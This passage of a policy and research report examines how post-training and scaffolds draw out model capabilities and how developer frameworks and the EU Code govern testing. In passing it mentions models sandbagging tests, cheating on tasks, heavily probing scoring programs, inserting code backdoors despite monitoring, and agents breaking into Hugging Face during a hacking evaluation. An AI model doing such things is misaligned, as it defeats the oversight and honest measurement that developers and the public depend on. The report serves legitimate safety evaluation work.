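Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason for the pattern. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point during training. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer y with probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability before training, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β at 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that was correct once in a thousand attempts becomes correct 96% of the time, while one that was correct once in a billion attempts is still correct only about once in 45,000.

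Li and Liu define elicitation as making behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it within a realistic budget, and creation as extending what the model can produce within that budget. By this definition, neither a higher score nor the name of the training method is enough to show whether training has created an ability. Training on examples can create one if the examples contain something new, and reinforcement learning can create one if it is combined with search, tools or other ways of reaching new solutions. Because the definition depends on a budget, the same ability can count as new if the budget is ten attempts but as existing if it is a million.

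Training also can't reward behaviour that the model never produces. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training encourages or discourages each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Replies and newer results

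Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this obstacle. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The roughly 60 solutions are too few to teach much mathematics, but they could teach a new way of approaching problems. The result shows that reinforcement learning can build on a little outside help, but not that it can extend a model's range on its own.

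The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to unfinished base models improved their results both with one attempt and with 32. When training on examples came first, reinforcement learning improved only the results with few attempts. However, 32 attempts are a much weaker test than 256.

An agent that uses tools can fail in ways that repeated attempts won't fix, because it may need the result of one search to know what to search for next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent on questions of this kind and gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new ones. It solved 81, compared with 77 for the base model, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning can teach agents new abilities. But the trained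 agent solved only five questions that the base model had missed, and missed one that the base model had solved. Six fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than one time in five. On their control task, mathematics without tools, the trained agent also gained three questions and lost three, although it had not trained on mathematics.

On long tasks, the larger effect of training may come from improved reliability. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, training that raises the success rate per step from 50% to 95% increases the chance of finishing from about one in a million to 36%. The model could already do each step half the time, but it can now finish a task that was out of reach in practice.

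The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the base model's limit. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested a version of this idea on three small models. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another added three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turned 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models learned each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts they solved none of 150 problems that combined the two.

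Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models. The third model's success rate with one attempt rose from zero to 48%. According to its records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems beforehand, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. When Qu first trained one of the unsuccessful models on 100 examples of combined operations, its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. The tasks are artificial, but they show that the same training can look useless or powerful depending on whether the model ever succeeds by itself.

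### Rewards that contain no information

Training with random rewards is another way to separate the two explanations, because these rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews results in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse.

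Memorisation may explain part of this. Given the first 60% of each problem in that benchmark, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that such training helps the model retrieve stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced steady gains on newly generated calculations, which the model could not have memorised.

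Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, nevertheless found some large gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of the same model, saved at different points in its initial training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. In one set of 16 runs, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. The earlier version never passed 9.5%. This much variation between runs is compatible with the unstable training that the other study found. Picking the best of 16 runs uses information about correct answers, but at most four bits, which is far too little to teach arithmetic.

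Mao and colleagues also found two versions that both scored 3.5% before training. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the original scores alone.

### Post-training is no longer always cheap

The experiments with small models may not represent how leading developers now train models. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems in their comparison of algorithms. They left open whether much larger training runs, which developers have since had strong reasons to try, would get past the base model's limits.

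In 2023, Davidson and colleagues described most enhancements as costing less than 1% as much as initial training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used about 100 times as much computing for initial training as for post-training. This changed around September 2024 with the methods behind reasoning models. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of initial training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older model with $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training. Post-training rises from about 1% to 9% of total training spending, although the amount spent on it stays the same.

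The amount of computing used for post-training also grew quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap with initial training in eight months if initial training stayed the same size. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, since by then post-training would make up much of all training computing. These are outside estimates from September 2025, so the exact share today is uncertain, but it is no longer safe to assume that a developer's post-training is a small addition to initial training.

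Several releases can also share most of one base model. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. The article compares this to a Formula 1 team that keeps its chassis and engine for a season and improves everything else. One release's score may therefore be a poor guide to the next release's performance, even if the base model hasn't changed.

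The 2023 premise still holds for some kinds of training. An outsider can adapt a finished model with a few good examples, or train a weaker one on a stronger model's answers, without repeating the work that produced the stronger model. Finding new solutions by reinforcement learning at the frontier, however, has become expensive.

### Which weights the evidence is about

A score after fine-tuning is direct evidence about the tuned model. It is also evidence about the base model if the training was too small or uninformative to have supplied the skill, as with training that used one example, 26 bytes of trained parameters or random rewards. The score is much weaker evidence about the base model after a long run of reinforcement learning or training on thousands of a stronger model's solutions. In those cases, the base model's success within many attempts is better evidence, provided that someone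 has checked for lucky guesses.

If training fails to bring out an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Two of Qu's models gained nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen a few examples, and Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models stayed below their real level when the examples were poor. Some developers include fine-tuning in their safety tests. To rule out an ability this way, a tester needs good examples or a model that already succeeds occasionally.

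Fine-tuning doesn't replace tests of the whole system. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it can't be used to estimate what tools and scaffolds would add. Training can also tie an ability to particular tools. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent with one search tool, and it showed no net gain in mathematics without that tool. A fine-tuned model still needs a scaffold and a token budget, and the best choices may differ from those for the base model.

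The cost of the training is often more useful for judging danger than whether the training creates an ability or brings out an existing one. Almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can obtain an ability that takes one training example, but far fewer people can obtain one that takes millions of dollars of reinforcement learning. That cost can fall sharply once a stronger model's solutions are available to copy.

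## What safety frameworks and regulators require of capability tests

To rule out an ability, a tester may have to try several scaffolds, large token budgets and some fine-tuning. For most leading models, the developer decides how much of this is enough, under a safety framework it wrote itself. A safety framework sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted one.

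These frameworks began as voluntary promises. California, New York and the EU have since started to require developers to write and publish them, and the EU has also set detailed rules for the tests.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

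The appendix on model evaluations in the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. It also calls for guarding against getting too little out of the model and being fooled by a model that underperforms on purpose. Its examples of what testers can adjust include the computing allowed per task, the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and fine-tuning.

The appendix then sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. For the second standard, the provider has to consider the products it plans to build on the model, as well as any it knows others have built on similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model.

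That last requirement could matter a lot. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 solved almost twice as many tasks in one scaffold as in another. A provider that knew of the better scaffold could hardly justify testing only in the worse one.

The Code sets no token budget. It requires evaluation teams to have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, but the provider judges what is enough. A fixed budget would soon have been too low, as happened with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without one, though, two providers can both claim to comply after running very different tests.

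A provider must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. It must later update its report to the European Commission's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing per task and changes in the products that use the model. For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. A model can therefore need a new assessment when its tools, computing budget or surrounding products change but its weights do not, as the relational view of capability implies it should.

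### Four times the computing, or six months

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from October 2024 to February 2026, had a more exact rule about when to test again. Under its last revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a quick preliminary check came first. Its purpose was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

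1. On automated tests in risky fields, the model had improved by "4x or more in Effective Compute".
2. "Six months’ worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

Effective compute resembles the compute-equivalent gain. If a model in initial training improves as much as it would have with K times the training compute, its effective compute has grown K-fold. Anthropic planned to track this during initial training, so the measure would have missed gains from a better scaffold. The second condition covered those gains, since a footnote listed better prompts and agent scaffolds among the elicitation methods and linked to the survey by Davidson and colleagues. The check applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need a full test even if its weights had not changed.

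Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. Elsewhere, the policy roughly estimates yearly gains of about 3 times from post-training enhancements and about 12 times (4.2 × 2.8) from larger and more efficient training. At those rates, better training alone would reach a fourfold gain in a little under seven months, so the two conditions would have been met about equally often. Enhancements alone would take about 15 months to reach fourfold and would add only a factor of 1.7 in six months.

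On average, then, six months was a cautious interval, but capability could also jump suddenly. Several single techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey gave more than a fivefold gain on favourable tasks, and such a technique could have appeared the day after a test. The policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a full assessment at any time, but the officer was not obliged to order one when a new technique came out.

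A full assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible enhancements improved surprisingly fast. "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The rule on elicitation had several parts:

- Researchers needed enough resources for their results to say something about realistic attackers.
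- They had to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so they tested versions of the model without safety training.
- They had to consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add.
- At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse.

They also had to forecast, informally, how much improvements in elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed that threshold. This rightly put the burden of proof on Anthropic, because a low score from weak elicitation is not by itself convincing evidence that a model lacks an ability.

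Version 1 had stricter written requirements. It called for tests every three months, 1% of computing for elicitation, and a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers. It also reports that the tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods.

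Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal. It moved to six months so that teams would not rush, and replaced the two figures with a general duty to match attackers. This history makes similar demands for exact numbers look less attractive, because Anthropic couldn't measure one of the numbers it had set itself.

### What version 3 dropped

Version 3.0 replaced most of this in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

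Anthropic has dropped both conditions for a new full assessment, along with the rule on elicitation. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some that only its staff use, and must include test results and other evidence of each model's capabilities. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. This phrase has no numerical threshold, unlike "notably more capable" in version 2. Anthropic must also analyse, within 30 days, any internal model that it finds to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

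Anthropic's policy still has a six-month limit, but the limit now applies to reports. The policy does not require Anthropic to retest an older model in newer scaffolds before writing the next report. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and may well do more testing than the policy requires, but readers can no longer use the policy to check whether it did enough.

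Anthropic (2026) gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace. This explains why Anthropic turned some promised safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, but it has little to do with how to run a test.

The second reason does concern testing. Anthropic had expected to be able to tell clearly whether a model had crossed its thresholds, but it couldn't. In biology, its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those results aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such trials end. Automated research posed a similar difficulty. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic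 judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for doing the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this judgment was becoming more subjective than it would like.

The elicitation rule existed to support claims that a model could not do something. Its loss matters less for known biological weapons, because Anthropic already assumes that its models might help a novice make one and keeps the matching safeguards in place, so it no longer needs to prove that they cannot. It still needs to prove inability for higher thresholds, such as help with novel weapons or the full automation of AI research. A rule about how hard testers must try to elicit those capabilities would be as useful as before.

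Williams and Freund discuss the rewrite at length, but neither they nor Anthropic's announcement covers its effect on elicitation. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because they value the Risk Reports. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive would favour weak elicitation, though they don't draw that conclusion.

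Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". A Risk Report must have an outside review only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers must judge the rigour of the analysis, so they could object to poor elicitation, but they have no written standard to apply.

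Version 3 also removed hacking from the policy. Version 2.2 had listed it as an ability to keep assessing, without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think hacking is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Some of the best public evidence on how much scores depend on token budgets comes from hacking, so it would have been a good area in which to keep an elicitation rule.

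### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure everything the attacker in a given scenario could get out of a model. Testers use the highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They adapt the tests to the access attackers are likely to have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI intends to release.

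OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly call for fine-tuning when testing a model that stays on the company's servers. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy did call for it, on the assumption that someone might steal the weights. OpenAI deals with theft through its security rules, which is reasonable only as long as they prevent it.

To identify the "best presently-available scaffolds," testers also have to try several on the task in question, because the developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model.

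OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to watch for better methods and reassess its tests as needed, but sets no interval for doing so. It requires new tests for every frontier model that it plans to release, and for any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even one used only inside the company. It also requires them when there is a big change in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights or the start of a fine-tuning service.

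In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting that framework after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin (2026). The November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) still uses the framework's two levels, High and Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way to Anthropic's, but earlier. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions dropped these figures. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and later versions of that model if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. Its tests have an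 alert level below the real threshold to give warning before the next round of tests. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build with it.

### The rules side by side

| | What testers must try | Whose skill they must match | Budget | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | State-of-the-art elicitation, for example with scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning | Likely misusers and expected users | Enough for long and repeated runs | When the case for accepting the risk weakens; report updates usually every six months for top models |
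| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Basic fine-tuning and no safety training; consider scaffolds and expert prompts | Realistic attackers | Enough to draw conclusions about those attackers | After a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of better elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Not stated | Not stated for tests | Not stated | No interval for tests; Risk Reports every three to six months |
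| OpenAI (2025) | Best available scaffolds, highest settings, few refusals; fine-tuning if the weights will be released | The attacker in the scenario | Highest settings | For new frontier models and major changes in use; otherwise as needed |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | People likely to build systems on the model | Not stated | When a later version is meaningfully more capable |

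None of the five gives a limit in tokens, attempts or dollars. Two developers could follow the same rule, choose the two budgets at which AISI measured time horizons of about 2 and 14 hours, and reach opposite conclusions about an eight-hour threshold. Requiring each developer to publish the budget it used would take very little effort and, unlike a fixed limit, would not soon go out of date.

### Rules about models, tests of systems

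The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends only on the computing used to train a model, so it treats danger as a property of the model. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations could fall outside the presumption even if a good scaffold made it more capable than a larger model that falls inside, though the Commission can still designate it by a separate decision. The Code's rules on elicitation differ because they treat capability as a property of the whole system.

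OpenAI's framework attributes capability sometimes to the model and sometimes to a larger system, within a single table. Most of its thresholds begin with what "the model" can do. But one version of the Critical threshold for hacking describes a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and one version of the Critical threshold for biology describes a model connected to laboratory equipment.

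In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, meaning that it could do what the threshold describes "with the right tools and access". OpenAI assigned this level to the model, although the evidence is about the model with tools.

That wording is sound for a positive finding, because one successful system is enough to justify labelling the model. It would have been risky for a finding that Astra was not Critical, because the label would also have covered tools and budgets that OpenAI hadn't tested.

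Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy defines its thresholds for "AI systems", though the company's reports cover models. Some of these thresholds include conditions that a benchmark score leaves out. For novel biological weapons, the policy describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. For automated research, one test is whether Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This makes a budget part of the threshold, as the notation B(M, H, T) would suggest. Oddly, the policy specifies the attacker's resources in a threshold but doesn't require testers to use comparable ones.

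The other test for automated research is whether AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. This depends on Anthropic's staff and computing as well as its models, so the test doesn't measure a model or a system in the usual sense. Elicitation in a test environment couldn't determine whether the test has been met. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

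### Where to place the duty

The practical case for regulating at the level of the model is strong. A few companies train the most capable models, while a law to control scaffolds would have to cover every programmer. Also, only the developer can delay a release, train the model to refuse, keep the weights secure and watch how customers use the model. If it plans to publish the weights, the test before release is the last one that can change that decision.

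The objection is that developers have to judge systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI concedes this by calling its test results a "lower bound", and Anthropic, in version 2 of its policy, called the effects of later enhancements "very difficult" to estimate. An automated search can produce a new scaffold in a day or two, much faster than any six-month testing cycle. The company that builds a powerful agent may also not be the one that developed the model, in which case the developer's framework doesn't bind it. Even under the EU Code, providers are expected to consider only the outside products they know about.

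Thorough testing before release can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing models during a hacking evaluation. Providing more tools and computing makes a test more like a real deployment, so it needs similar precautions.

How much these objections matter depends mostly on who holds the weights. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a judgment that it is below a threshold only has to hold until the next test, because the developer can try new scaffolds as they appear and then tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, the judgment has to hold for as long as anyone uses them, against every later scaffold and budget. The same test result could therefore justify offering a model as a service but not releasing its weights.

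For hosted models, the requirements are weakest on when a developer must test again. Making the developer responsible for testing can work even though capability depends on the whole system, provided that a better scaffold or a much larger affordable computing budget triggers new tests. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required new tests at fixed intervals, which was crude but easy for an outsider to check. OpenAI's promise to reassess "as needed" covers the same developments, but OpenAI alone decides when reassessment is needed.

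## How far testing must go before a below-threshold judgment holds

Developers mostly decide for themselves when they have tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers a way to check that decision. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that puts an upper limit on how well particular models will do on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. A score of 30% doesn't meet this definition unless the tester also argues that nobody in that deployment will get the model to score above a stated figure.

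In one of Redwood Research's examples, a model might put backdoors (hidden ways into a program) in the code it writes for a company, and the risk is measured by how many it inserts. Testers build similar programming problems, prompt the model to insert backdoors despite monitoring, and use the results to estimate how many it could insert in real use. If the company's code is harder to monitor than the test problems, the estimate will be too low, however good the prompting was.

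### Testers in place of attackers

When the concern is misuse, the upper limit holds if the testers are more capable than the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would be more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model and would probably outnumber them. If the contractors can't get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either.

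The test team has to be compared with the whole group, because only one member needs to succeed. If 200 criminal gangs work independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a scaffold that works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. A test team more skilled than any single gang could easily miss a scaffold that one of them finds.

This reasoning works for a fixed deployment, in which the model and everything around it stay the same. Over time, people publish better scaffolds and training methods, so for a single test to keep holding, the testers would have to be better than everyone who will ever work on these methods. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Its solution is to treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat the test in each. The testers can read the same new papers as the terrorists,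 so they stay ahead of the terrorists, even if not of the whole field. Repeating the test helps only while the developer controls the weights and can still act on the result.

A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, so testers need some evidence that it is really trying.

Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures of elicitation. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. A model's best method may therefore be one no expert would use, and training the model to copy experts could make it perform worse.

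### Which failures are easy to fix

Testers can't try everything, so they need some way to estimate what further work would add. METR (2024) published guidelines that do this by examining the failures that remain after a moderate effort:

1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on a development set of tasks and find out why it failed.
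3. Improve the training, prompts and scaffold until every major cause of failure has had attention. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.
4. Run the improved agent on a separate test set.
5. Read the failed runs. Where the cause is easy to fix, repair it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Leave the other failures as they are.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small change would fix it on almost any task. For example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might submit its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unused. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Checking every step catches mistakes on some tasks but may make the agent run out of tokens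 on others. Testers can either repair spurious failures during the final test or try to fix them beforehand and accept any that remain.

Kimi K3's failure to move a text box in Li and colleagues' experiment looks spurious by this standard, because the scaffold had no default time limit on commands and adding one would help on almost any task.

How testers sort the failures can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent passes 20 of 100 test tasks, and testers class 15 of the failures as spurious, 10 as trade-offs and 55 as real. The score is 20% if they repair nothing, up to 35% if they repair the spurious failures and up to 45% if they also repair the trade-offs. Counting a repaired run as a success is cautious because it may overstate the agent's ability, since the agent might have failed later for another reason. Rerunning the task is more accurate but takes longer.

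Because so much depends on judgment, METR wants a third party to read the transcripts and check the classification. It also warns that if excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score, the testers may be manipulating the result. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest a fault in the task or the agent. Testers can check the whole procedure by applying it to a well-understood model or to one with a deliberately hidden ability.

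At the end of testing, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and don't expect another team to find one. METR would ideally have another team try to find one. This gives testers a stopping rule that outsiders can check, unlike a promise of "significant effort".

METR had not carried out a full evaluation under these guidelines when it published them, and it described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. In an overview of its testing resources, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. It also warned that testers may overestimate a model by treating real failures as spurious, or underestimate it when they can't recognise an easy fix.

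METR (2024) added two useful rules in an accompanying protocol. The first deals with chance. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, testers must either repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below it, with a correction for checking several times, or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeats only average out luck on the same tasks, so testers need more tasks if the selection happens to be unrepresentative.

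Under the second rule, the computing budget must be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $400 in labour, so the agent gets at least $800 of computing. In AISI's study with Irregular, hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. METR's rule is generous by comparison, and its budget grows with the length of the task, unlike a fixed token cap.

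AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* helps researchers find out whether an elicitation technique works. It asks them to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a small pilot study and keep training tasks out of the test. They also look for and fix glaring failures, as METR's guidelines require, and record techniques that didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

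AISI also varies the elicitation to represent attackers with different scaffold-building skills, subject knowledge and computing budgets. A chemist with no programming experience may write excellent prompts but be unable to run a team of agents. The same model can therefore be below a threshold for one attacker and above it for another.

Full tests are expensive. The short runs that Jorgensen and colleagues tried can't replace them, but can help a tester decide which models need a full test.

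### Adding a margin to a score

Suppose a threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 30%, plus or minus 6 points. The testers used one ordinary scaffold and a modest computing budget. They estimate from earlier experiments that a better scaffold would add 8 points and a larger budget would add 10.

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 24% | 30% | 36% |
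| With 8 points for a better scaffold | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| With 10 more for a larger budget | 42% | 48% | 54% |

The central estimate stays below the threshold but the high end does not, so under METR's rule the testers must do more work or treat the model as above the threshold. If the ±6 is a 95% interval and errors follow a bell curve, the true figure has about a 26% chance of exceeding 50%.

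Adding 8 and 10 assumes that the scaffold and the budget rescue different tasks and that neither makes the other more effective. Out of every 100 tasks, the scaffold would rescue 8 that the model now fails, and the budget would rescue 10. If these are all different tasks, the estimate is 48%. If the budget's 10 include all of the scaffold's 8, the two together add only 10 points and the estimate is 40%. But the agent may be wasting its extra tokens by repeating itself, and a better scaffold may stop that. The two together might then add 25 points, for an estimate of 55%, so simple addition can also give too low an estimate.

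The allowances are uncertain too. If each could be wrong by 5 points either way, and all the errors are independent, the combined margin of error is √(6² + 5² + 5²), or about 9 points. This raises the high end to 57% and the chance of being above the threshold to about a third.

Testing more tasks would reduce only the original 6-point margin, which corresponds to about 220 tasks at a score of 30%. Even if the testers knew the allowances perfectly, they would need a 2-point margin to bring the high end down to 50%. That would take about nine times as many tasks, or 2,000.

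It is usually better to measure the improvements directly than to estimate allowances for them. The testers could run the model in the better scaffold with the larger budget, so they would no longer need to assume how the two improvements combine. If the model scores 40%, plus or minus 6, the high end is 46%, which leaves 4 points below the threshold for improvements made after the test.

An allowance for better scaffolds, even a measured one, may not carry over to a new model or a different kind of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the visual games of ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The lower score already used the maximum reasoning setting. A tester who had allowed 8 points for a better scaffold would have expected about 71%.

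### METR's judgment on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published a judgment on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and most of the reasoning behind that judgment. METR asked whether models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people. It thought both unlikely.

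The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for ways in which this could be a serious underestimate:

- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.
- It tried two other scaffolds, though not on exactly the same tasks. Both seemed to do worse, and the horizon in OpenAI's own Codex was under an hour.
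- It removed seven tasks that turned out to be faulty, which raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It counted runs in which the model had cheated as successes instead of failures. Together with the removal of the faulty tasks, this raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR projected the growth of time horizons in OpenAI's models to April 2026, assuming that OpenAI might have had a similar model 60 days before release. It used 13 hours 25 minutes, a figure that only 2.5% of its simulated projections exceeded, and did not add separate allowances for scaffolds and budgets. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger.

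The 20-hour figure was hard to test because METR had not shown that its tasks could measure a horizon that long. To estimate the longest horizon they could measure, METR considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks.

The projection also assumes that growth continues at its past rate. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If some of the past growth came from that easier range, METR's projection may have been too high, which is the safer mistake. But METR warned that a breakthrough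 or a very large increase in computing could break the trend.

METR also relied on unchecked assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and gave it confidential information to support the 20-hour limit. Asking OpenAI makes sense because the developer probably knows more than anyone about how to get the most out of its model, but people outside both organisations can't confirm the answers.

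METR also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. METR collected most of its published results after that and sent OpenAI a first draft on 14 November.

Despite these weaknesses, the judgment was reasonable for its stated purpose. The high end of the measured interval would have had to more than triple to reach 20 hours, and METR limited its conclusion to six months. The judgment did not cover misuse, so it provided little evidence about what a criminal could do with the model. METR also reported no fine-tuning of its own.

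### When the test no longer gives a limit

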